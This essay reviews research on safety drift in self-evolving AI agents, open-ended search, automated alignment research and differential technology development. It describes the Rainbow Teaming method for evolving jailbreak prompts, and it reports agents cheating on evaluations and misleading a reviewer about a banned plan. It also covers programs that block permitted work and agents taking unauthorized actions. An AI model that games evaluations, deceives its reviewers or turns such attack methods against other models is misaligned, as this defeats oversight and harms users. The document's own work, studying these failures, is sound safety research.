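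Memories of harmless tasks can be enough to make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when seven models were given memories from harmless tasks only, unsafe behaviour increased in every model on all three benchmarks. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to where they had started (38% and 17%), which rules out longer prompts as the main cause. The memories contained many examples of completing tasks and none of declining to act. Adding examples of refusal reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

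Some of this increase occurred because the agents became more capable rather than more careless. When the researchers read cases from a household benchmark, they found that in 18–39% of them, depending on the model, the memories had mainly fixed a formatting problem that had previously stopped the agent from completing the harmful task.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with identical assistants that could not. The researchers searched for task sequences in which only the self-changing assistant failed. In the resulting set, the self-changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, but that zero is largely a result of the selection. Across all the candidate tasks the researchers tried, the self-changing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts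 (32%), and the others failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). Even that comparison is somewhat biased against the self-changing assistants, because the researchers kept revising tasks to make those assistants fail.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied contamination rather than spontaneous drift. They alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones and let agents save what they had learned as reusable skills. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of them the agent caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. On one of the agents, a filter that checked skills when the agent saved and reused them cut the rate of this harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

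*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to open-ended search. The researchers used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar program, OpenEvolve, and had language models make permission-checking programs more efficient. One shortcut was to store the result of a check and reuse it until the permission's version number changed, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then added a rule that let a permission lapse without a new version number. This made 22 of 24 programs optimized by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe, while the slow original program still worked.

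In 48 further runs with an archive of past programs, 22 kept choosing an unsafe program until the experiment ended. The archive ranked programs by their old test scores, and nobody had retested them under the new rule. The archives in all 22 of those runs already contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 runs passed the original tests, but 5 did not fully pass a set of new tests, and 3 of those 5 did something unauthorized.

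This is the best evidence in these studies that open-ended search has failures of its own. A search that keeps old discoveries as stepping stones also keeps its old evaluations of them, which can become outdated. But the same archive also preserved the remedy, which a search that discarded its past discoveries would have had to find again.

### What the researchers had to build

| Study | What already existed | What the researchers made |
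| --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | Published self-training, memory and workflow systems | Test cases and a simulated tool-making loop |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two published memory systems, seven models | A control with text of equal length |
| Das and colleagues | Three language models | A simulated assistant that edits itself, and a search for failures |
| Mao and colleagues | Four agents, six ways of learning skills | 525 tasks, a test environment and a filter |
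| Zhang and colleagues | Parts of two evolutionary coding systems | Permission tasks and an editing loop |
| Ferguson and Lalejini | A standard programming problem | A simple evolutionary program |

These teams needed to run a system many times while controlling its memory, random seeds or tests, but none had to invent a more capable open-ended system. The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that safety researchers must *run* such systems, not that they must build them. Building better ones is unnecessary for this kind of result and adds a risk of capability spillover.

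However, the table covers failures that existing systems already have. Someone who wants to study a search that sets its own goals in a rich world may find no suitable system to borrow. Even so, the untested proposals from 2020 would require only modest building, since MAP-Elites and POET already exist.

### Do small systems tell us about capable ones?

A less capable system is safer to study, but it may also be less representative of the systems people worry about.

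Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that findings carry over from small models to larger ones. Their models ranged from Qwen3-8B, small enough for a university to run, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and harmless memories made all of them less safe. A laboratory with only the smallest model would have discovered the effect but badly overestimated how unsafe Claude was. On the browser tasks, the rate of unsafe behavior rose from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 23% for Claude.

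The permission experiment suggests the opposite. After the rule change, the programs optimized by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, and those optimized by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's programs became unsafe in large numbers. One plausible explanation is that Sol, the stronger model, found more aggressive shortcuts, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. A researcher who had used Qwen alone would have concluded that the rule change was harmless. That researcher would still have seen a different failure, because when the rules stayed the same, Qwen was the model most likely to leave the system with a failed program and no working replacement.

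In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers repeatedly ran an AI agent on scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering were similar each time, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. If that holds generally, a few small runs will be least informative about the surprising discoveries that open-ended search is meant to produce. And in Clune's scenario of a sudden jump, a system does very little until it has enough computing power, so a small version would give no warning.

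Small systems are more useful for finding mechanisms than for predicting rates. An archive that relies on outdated scores can preserve a dangerous program whichever language model writes the code. The rate of 22 out of 48, by contrast, is weak evidence about any other system. Researchers can also test how well results transfer. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training POET's walkers in one simulation and trying them in another with altered physics, as an easy substitute for the real world. Safety researchers could do something similar with models by recording predictions based on small ones before testing large ones.

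### Whether theory, logs or audits could do instead

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, tried to derive safety drift mathematically. They represent safe behaviour as a probability distribution $\pi^*$ over possible texts, and consider a group of agents that train only on their own output. $\Theta_t$ is the state of the group after round $t$. Since nothing comes in from outside, the agents cannot gain information about $\pi^*$:

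$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality shows that the information cannot rise, but not that it must fall. The argument that it falls depends on how training samples are drawn. If a type of safe behaviour $A$ has probability $P_t(A)$, the chance that it is missing from $N$ training samples is $(1-P_t(A))^N$. A response that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. Wang and colleagues assume that behaviour missing from the training data tends to fade, so rare safe responses gradually disappear.

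The derivation gives real insight into a mechanism, and it didn't require building anything. But it depends on that last assumption and on complete isolation, and an agent whose developers keep testing and correcting it isn't isolated. The paper's headline claim is that a continuously evolving, isolated and safe society of agents is impossible, but the derivation shows only a tendency under certain conditions and doesn't establish how fast the drift would be.

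Wang and colleagues then looked for the effect in logs from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents there had founded a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and some had contributed to a thread about destroying human civilization. Without a comparison group, the logs can't show whether the agents had drifted or were role-playing from the start.

Logs can support more systematic work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) classifies the edits in agents' search records to find out which changes matter and why some runs stall. But the replay experiment shows that records can miss important changes. Ferguson and Lalejini traced the main line of descent in the population whose chance of success jumped from 1% to 40%, and found no mutation at that point. They could detect the jump only by restarting the run.

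Kumar and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict, from a fighter's source code alone, what share of human-written opponents it would beat or tie. The model explained 46% of the variation in that share, which is impressive given how chaotic the battles are. But it was trained on fighters that had already been through those battles, so its predictions depended on many earlier simulations.

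Ecoffet and colleagues also draw evidence from nature. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But the cane toads introduced to Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were brought in to solve. These cases are a reason for humility, but they are less useful for designing a safeguard.

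Audits of other people's systems look like the best substitute for building one, and much of the drift research consists of such audits. They work if the auditor can rerun the system and change one thing at a time, and they work better if the auditor can also read the system's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, but it also flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool the agent had written, where the reasoning can look harmless. The researchers had to leave out one of their three models because its developer encrypts its reasoning.

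### Do insiders change the field, or does the field change them?

The claim that outsiders cannot shape norms has the least evidence behind it, though it is plausible because the people who design a system choose its defaults. Kumar and colleagues, who included researchers at Sakana AI, chose their fighting game partly because its programs are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine and cannot run anywhere else. That choice built containment into the experiment from the start, which an outside critic could only have recommended.

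But being an insider isn't always enough to get others to work on a safety problem. Ecoffet and colleagues had about as much standing in the field as anyone. Several of the later drift studies cite their paper, but no one seems to have taken up their selective discovery benchmark in six years.

People who mainly tested other researchers' agents have had some influence. Five months after Shao and colleagues published their work on misevolution, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk assessment of leading models, included tests for it. This shows influence on evaluators, but not that designers changed anything. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also not clear-cut, since Qihan Ren and Dongrui Liu, who co-wrote the misevolution paper, had already co-written a survey that describes self-evolving agents as a path to superintelligence.

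Someone who joins a field gains colleagues, a reputation and perhaps company shares that depend on its success. Clune's career doesn't show how strongly these influence a researcher's views, because the evidence that self-improving AI was coming grew over the same years as his financial stake. A safety researcher who worries about this influence could work with published components and avoid a financial stake.

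That option requires a published system to study. Zhang and colleagues could test the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive because they had its code. If companies keep their most capable systems private, outsiders will be able to study only older or weaker ones. That would strengthen the case for joining a company that already has such a system, or for negotiating access to it, but not the case for building another one.

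## The case for redirecting open-ended methods towards safety

If safety researchers mostly need to run open-ended systems rather than invent stronger ones, they can take a middle position: keep the methods, but change what people use them for or the order in which the work happens. People who hold this position propose quite different things:

- Aim the search at existing models, to find the ways they fail.
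- Use open-ended search only where a failure would do little harm, or where a reliable check exists.
- Require safety work before anyone deploys an open-ended system.

These proposals are independent. A company can search its chatbot for flaws every week and still release a self-improving agent that nobody has checked.

### Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A program that only tries to maximize its success rate tends to find one trick and repeat it, so Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many niches. Their niches form a grid of ten kinds of risk, such as self-harm or criminal planning, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The program repeats four steps:

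1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the target model and collect its answer.
4. Have a second language model, the judge, compare this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

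The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because a search can reach the top of a fixed scale, after which scores no longer distinguish better prompts.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or changed prompts only within their own cells, so the stepping stones it takes from open-ended search contributed to the result. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate to 99% but made the prompts much more alike.

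The researchers then trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. The attack success rate on 300 prompts held back from training fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time. The 39% figure is the more realistic measure of safety, since a determined attacker will look for new prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to help, but they did not test this.

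The success rates also depend on the judge. On a benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours, one automatic classifier counted 66 successes among 1,000 prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. In a cybersecurity version, an automatic classifier counted every prompt as successful, while human experts counted 80–94%.

### Searching for abilities nobody thought to test

Rainbow Teaming can't discover kinds of harm that its designers left off the grid. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses no grid. Instead, one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. The scientist writes each task as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule, and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. It drops tasks that aren't interestingly different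 from earlier ones. The archive records each remaining task as an ability if the subject consistently succeeds, or as a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about $0.10 each, and about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end of the run. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

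Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Agreement was lower on the tasks they found very difficult, which matter most for an advanced model. One of the paper's examples of success shows why this is a problem. The task describes three views of a solid object, but read literally, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view five. GPT-4o answered five, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

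*OpenART* (2026) uses a similar approach to test agents. It keeps each agent's task and safety rules fixed and evolves only the environment. This avoids some of the difficulty of judging tasks that a model has just invented. Across more than 10,000 scenarios, unsafe effects could stay hidden for a long time, so short tests would have missed them.

### Automated researchers that repair models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before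 seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score for the other agents to read.

A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks, without showing the agents the test questions. For each benchmark it calculated

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

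According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though those models were still small by 2026 standards. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

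For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

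The repairs may have reduced general ability more than the summary suggests. The study rejected a method only if it caused a statistically significant drop in ability, which usually required a drop of 11–13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5–12 points for five of them.

The study is also better evidence for automated research than for open-ended search. The agents worked towards fixed scores and converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. The variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly while the scores rose. In two extra runs, a judge rejected proposals that were not novel enough. In an audit with invented scenarios, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

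It is also unclear how well such results transfer to the models that companies release. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Claude agents outperformed people at training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, but The Decoder reported that the results vanished in production. The August study was a more realistic test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was trying to raise that same score.

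### Restricting the search to safe domains

Sheth and colleagues note that mistakes matter less in some applications than in others. A bad result does less harm in a computer game than in a drug trial. For risky uses such as scientific experiments, they would either stop open-ended systems from taking actions whose consequences could be catastrophic and hard to foresee, or run the systems in faithful simulations. Chen and colleagues consider their own automated research comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, determines whether a repair worked.

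However, a domain often has low stakes or good checks but not both. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a picture is interesting, but a dull picture does little harm. In software, automatic tests catch many errors with little effort, which makes coding a convenient domain for self-improving agents, but the stakes are higher because better coding agents can help build better AI systems. A rule that permitted open-ended search wherever a good check exists would therefore allow some of the research that worries people most. Requiring low stakes as well would exclude that research, along with much of what makes open-ended search valuable.

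### Requiring safety work before deployment

Sheth and colleagues make the most detailed case for putting safety first. Their 2025 preprint was titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, and the version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a stronger title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Their argument is conceptual, and Shao and colleagues describe their own experiments on safety drift as an empirical complement to it.

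Sheth and colleagues define safety for open-ended systems as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks. They think the common engineering definition of a safety failure, a departure from intended behaviour, doesn't work here because nobody can list the possible errors of a system whose products are new. In the 2026 version, risk also depends on time, so developers have to manage it over the whole run and be ready to stop early.

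They derive the unpredictability of these systems from the definition of novelty, under which an observer who stops learning will keep being surprised. But an observer who can't predict an artifact may still be able to predict whether it will be safe, as the example of the endless composer shows. An observer who keeps watching also gets better at predicting, by the definition of learnability. The derivation therefore supports continuous monitoring but doesn't show that the systems are dangerous.

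Sheth and colleagues suggest several safeguards as directions for research, including these three:

**Constrained exploration** keeps the search within a distance $\epsilon$ of behaviour that people already consider safe. A formula might measure the distance in simple domains, and a language model could estimate it in complex ones. This limit could fail gradually if each accepted behaviour becomes a new reference point, because $n$ steps can then take the search as far as $n\epsilon$ from where it started. Distance is also an imperfect guide to harm. In the permission-checking experiment, unchanged programs became unsafe because the rules around them had changed.

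**A complexity budget** limits how complicated an artifact can be, so that people can still evaluate it. Developers could adjust the budget over time. The preprint doesn't explain how to measure complexity. Length is the obvious measure, but it would rule out a million-line proof that a computer can verify and allow a one-page recipe for a poison.

**Co-evolving oversight** uses a second open-ended system to judge the safety of the first, and the two develop together. In a related proposal, a specialized system searches for harmful artifacts in advance, so that people can intervene if the main search comes close to one. Both need a way to recognize harm in something new.

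### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system faces a trade-off between speed (how quickly it produces artifacts), novelty (how original each artifact is) and safety. They write in the main text of the preprint that optimizing two of the three "often compromises the third", but make the stronger claim in a diagram caption that a system can't satisfy all three at once.

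The preprint claims that designers must choose between speed, safety and novelty, but it doesn't show this. Its examples show only that designers set different priorities: drug discovery proceeds slowly for safety, games accept more risk for variety, and self-driving cars put quick and reliable responses ahead of novelty. The preprint also defines safety here as obeying predefined constraints, although it argues elsewhere that nobody can define the errors of an open-ended system in advance.

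The derivation by Wang and colleagues can't support this claim, because it concerns isolation and says nothing about speed or novelty.

A weaker version of the claim is easy to defend. Suppose that an artifact of novelty $n$ takes $k(n)$ hours to check, that more novel artifacts take longer, and that the checkers have $C$ hours a day. If they must check everything, the system can produce at most

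$$s \le \frac{C}{k(n)}$$

usable artifacts a day. With a fixed number of checkers, more novelty then means less speed. But better tools can reduce the checking time, as proof-checking software does in mathematics. On this view, the trade-off is a bottleneck that safety research can widen, which is a good reason to invest in checking.

### Before deployment or before development?

Sheth and colleagues oppose broad limits on the development of open-ended AI. Yet they also say the risks must be addressed "before further development", which, taken literally, would be such a limit. Their request for safety work before large-scale deployment is milder. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from a co-author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, instead calls for safety research to advance "alongside capabilities". *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a separate paper on open-ended AI,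 also calls for the two to proceed "together, not in sequence".

| When the safety work happens | What a laboratory could do in the meantime |
| --- | --- |
| Before large-scale deployment | Build and improve the system, and use it internally |
| Alongside capabilities | The same, provided that safety work keeps pace |
| Before further development | Study the existing system without improving it |

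The most charitable reading is that "addressed" means studied, not solved. That reading fits the preprint's practical proposals, none of which requires research to stop. It recommends that funders urge researchers to consider risks, that companies test their safeguards, and that governments require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

But if risk changes throughout a run, deployment is a strange point at which to start requiring safeguards. A company might use a self-improving system only for its own research, and the system could still become dangerous. Most of the proposed safeguards work while the system is running, so it would be more consistent with the paper's argument to require them before any long run of a capable system, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

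In their preprint, Sheth and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their position. Too much caution might hold the field back, especially if current systems are too weak to do serious harm and safety work could wait. Or safeguards might be futile because the systems are inherently uncontrollable. Sheth and colleagues accept that their approach might slow progress, but they think it is essential to design safety in from the start. They also point out that rules can prevent some failures even if they can't prevent all of them, and that a search can explore freely within the limits those rules set. This answers the claim of futility well, though it is less reassuring if a single missed failure could be catastrophic.

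### Tools that also help builders and attackers

The two search tools, which Clune counts among the safety uses of open-ended methods, can also make AI more capable. When Samvelyan and colleagues changed the grid and the judge in Rainbow Teaming, the program found trivia questions that a model answered wrongly, which a developer could use for training. Lu and colleagues note that a model could use their method to generate its own challenges and improve.

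The tools can also help attackers, who could develop attacks on a freely available model and use them on a commercial one. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming evolved against one model were on average about half as successful against others. Those evolved against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o up to 66% of the time.

The main reply is that developers can search first. They can test a model before release and train it on the results, while most attackers can only try prompts. Attacks still succeeded 39% of the time after one round of repairs, so this advantage is only partial. It also depends on developers repeating the search as attackers find new methods. Attackers may be able to remove the repairs from downloadable models by training them further.

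### Failures that are hard to measure

An automated researcher needs a score that it can try to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to work towards if a failure were too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may only appear after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

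Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research can be dangerous when people judge the results poorly, because they may miss its errors. According to a theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), when the measure is bad, more effective search can raise the measured score faster without producing the intended behaviour.

Monitors confirmed that agents in the Anthropic study cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods. In most cases, the agent reran the same method to get a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

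These studies have no data on how laboratories spend their money and attention, so they can't show whether measurable failures would crowd out the others. Automation could help by freeing people for harder problems, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. It could also give laboratories improving scores to show the public, and so less reason to look for new problems. Methods like Automated Capability Discovery could counter this by finding unlisted failures, which researchers could turn into new benchmarks. But the method's automatic judge was least reliable on the hardest tasks, so people would still have to check the most important findings.

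### Overseeing an evolving overseer

An overseer that evolves can develop faults of its own. *Beyond Fixed Representations* warns that if a system could extend its own standards of evaluation, that ability would make it both open-ended and hard to constrain.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tested a partial solution in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. Their program improves both agents and the evaluators that grade them, but it divides the search into periods and keeps one evaluator fixed during each. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have graded. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it scores higher than the old one. The program then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. This avoids the problem in the permission-checking experiment, where archives kept unsafe programs because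 of outdated scores.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true score on the known examples, and suppose that each estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$. Then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

A replacement can therefore be at most slightly worse than its predecessor, but this guarantee covers only examples like those in the set. To use this method for safety, people would first need to label a collection of artifacts as safe or harmful, and an open-ended search is meant to produce artifacts unlike any in that collection.

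Iacob and colleagues also suspect that a fixed set of examples limits how good an evaluator can become. In some experiments, they added AI-written work that earlier evaluators had accepted, and rewarded new evaluators for rejecting it. This produced reviewers that were equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers. But the standard then changes from one period to the next, so the program loses some of the stability the fixed examples provided.

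Better evaluators also produced more capable agents. On a set of programming tasks, the best agent passed 82.1% when its code reviewer evolved alongside it, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search without one. A laboratory that developed such a reviewer to catch unsafe code could also use it to build a better coding agent.

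## The case for slowing open-endedness research relative to alignment

The case for slowing open-ended search, or at least for not adding to it, depends on whether the work speeds up capability more than safety. A code reviewer that catches unsafe programs and also produces better coding agents, for example, speeds up both.

### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that society probably can't stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that it can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted defenses against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to build weapons.

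Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned this into a principle for governments, companies and funders. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technology makes a risky technology less risky. Alignment methods belong here.
- Defensive technology protects people from the harm that a risky technology can do. Software that finds and repairs security holes before an attacker uses them is an example.
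- Substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The principle is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies will matter and can influence how soon they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a complication he calls technology coupling, in which work on one technology tends to lead to another. For example, an attempt to copy a human brain in software might first produce AI that is partly modelled on the brain and that nobody understands. Open-ended search may be coupled to general AI in the same way. Clune expected it to generate many innovations that conventional AI research could use, so even research on evolving harmless pictures might bring powerful AI nearer.

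Clune also supplied most of the other premises for applying the principle to open-ended search. In 2019 he thought, with high uncertainty, that AI-generating algorithms were more likely than not to reach general AI before the manual path. He expected people to have less control over the values of an AI produced this way. He also noted that AI systems routinely surprise researchers with strategies nobody intended, and he expected more such surprises as the algorithms grew more powerful. If all this is right, open-ended search brings powerful AI nearer and makes it harder to align. A cautious person should then stay out unless their own work does more for alignment than for capability. The exception is needed because a single project can do more good than harm even if the path is dangerous overall.

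### A model with two dates

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that dangerous capability is 5 years away and adequate alignment methods are 6 years away. For 12 months, people will be able to build a dangerous system but not to align it. A project brings alignment forward by $a$ months and capability forward by $c$ months, which changes the gap $G$ to

$$G' = G - a + c.$$

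If alignment lags capability by 12 months, a project that brings alignment forward by 3 months and capability by 1 month cuts the gap to 10 months. If those numbers are reversed, the gap widens to 14. Delaying capability alone by 2 months also cuts the gap to 10, so in this model slowing capability is as good as speeding up alignment by the same amount.

The test is stricter than requiring a project to have some safety benefit, because the project that widened the gap to 14 months would meet that requirement. It is more lenient than banning all work that advances capability, which would rule out the project that cut the gap to 10 months.

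Clune's point about control requires another term. If a project draws developers towards designs that are harder to align, the alignment work itself takes longer, by $h$ months:

$$G' = G - a + c + h.$$

If the project that contributed 3 months to alignment and 1 month to capability also popularizes a kind of system that needs 4 more months of alignment work, the gap grows to 14 months. This extra work matters more for open-ended search than for most AI research. A faster chip, for example, speeds up capability but doesn't make the resulting AI's values harder to control.

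### When alignment research has to wait for advanced systems

The model assumes that alignment researchers can work at full speed whatever the state of AI. That assumption fails if some of their work requires systems close to the dangerous ones. Suppose that preparatory alignment work finishes at time $P$, and that suitable test systems appear at time $S$. Researchers then need a further period $W$ to study them, while dangerous systems follow the test systems after a period $D$. The dates for alignment ($A$) and dangerous capability ($C$) become

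$$A = \max(P,S) + W, \qquad C = S + D.$$

With $P=3$, $S=4$, $W=2$ and $D=1$ years, alignment still arrives in year 6 and danger in year 5. But the advice changes:

- Finishing the preparatory work 3 months sooner achieves nothing, because researchers must wait for the test systems anyway.
- Bringing the test systems forward by a month also brings both final dates forward by a month, so the gap stays at 12.
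- Slowing capability research today delays both dates equally, and the gap again stays at 12.
- Slowing it once the test systems exist, but before the dangerous ones do, removes a month from the gap for each month of delay.

On these assumptions, a researcher who leaves the field now does not change the gap, while a 12-month pause starting in year 4 closes it. This is a serious argument for saving political effort for a later slowdown rather than using it on an early one.

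Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much alignment work can start early. The experiments on safety drift suggest that a good deal can, since small models revealed several of the drift's causes.

Clune's scenario of a sudden jump would make waiting riskier. If an open-ended search goes from doing little to being dangerous in a single run, $D$ is close to zero. The gap in the example then grows from 12 months to 24, and there is no time for the late pause. Conventional AI seems less likely to have this problem, because developers release a series of gradually stronger models that researchers can study.

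### Measuring capability spillover

The hard part of applying either version is estimating $c$ for work done in the name of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this effect a capabilities externality, by analogy with pollution that a factory's owner doesn't pay for. They want safety researchers to choose work that improves safety relative to general capability, and they offer a questionnaire for checking whether a project advances general goals such as reasoning, planning and efficiency. The list of goals also includes recursive self-improvement and "open-ended goals", so by this standard most work on making open-ended search stronger would count as capability research, whatever its motive.

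A questionnaire relies on researchers to judge their own work. Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, tried a statistical approach in *Safetywashing*. They collected many language models' scores on ordinary capability tests and put them on a common scale. They then computed the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between models. If $B_{ij}$ is the scaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's general capability is

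$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}v_j.$$

Finally, "Safetywashing" checked whether models with higher capability scores ($c_i$) also ranked higher on tests presented as measures of safety, and on several tests they did. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, tracked general capability closely. A laboratory could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher score as safety progress, which is the practice the paper's title refers to. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

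The correlation across finished models was a valuable warning about benchmarks. It shows whether capability research raises a safety score, but it can't show spillover, which is when safety research raises capability.

The work led to better tests. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by first asking a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a laboratory can't show progress on a test like this merely by scaling up.

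To measure spillover directly, researchers have to apply a safety method and test whether the system's abilities change. The experiment with evolving code reviewers came close, but it measured only the immediate effect. It would miss any gain that followed if another laboratory read the paper and used the idea in a stronger system.

### Christiano's defense of work that advances both

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method and later led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. The company used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a wave of investment in AI. Some people worried about AI risk concluded that RLHF,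 an alignment technique, had sped up the AI race.

Christiano answered them in an essay on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose answers people can't judge. He also thought the harm was small, because other techniques could have made models almost as useful and commercial developers would have adopted RLHF before long. Safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to advance capability, so the capability progress they caused by accident should be a small share of the total. He expected that holding the method back would lead people to underestimate their models for longer, and that progress would then speed up abruptly when they noticed what the models could do.

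In terms of the model, Christiano claimed that $c$ was small and $a$ was larger, and critics disputed both claims. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the discussion that ChatGPT had drawn large sums into AI and that RLHF was partly responsible. On this view, a technique's capability effect includes the money and talent that a successful product attracts. Others doubted the safety benefit, since a method that rewards answers people like can teach a model to look aligned without being aligned. Christiano regarded RLHF as insufficient for systems smarter than people, but as a step towards methods that might be sufficient.

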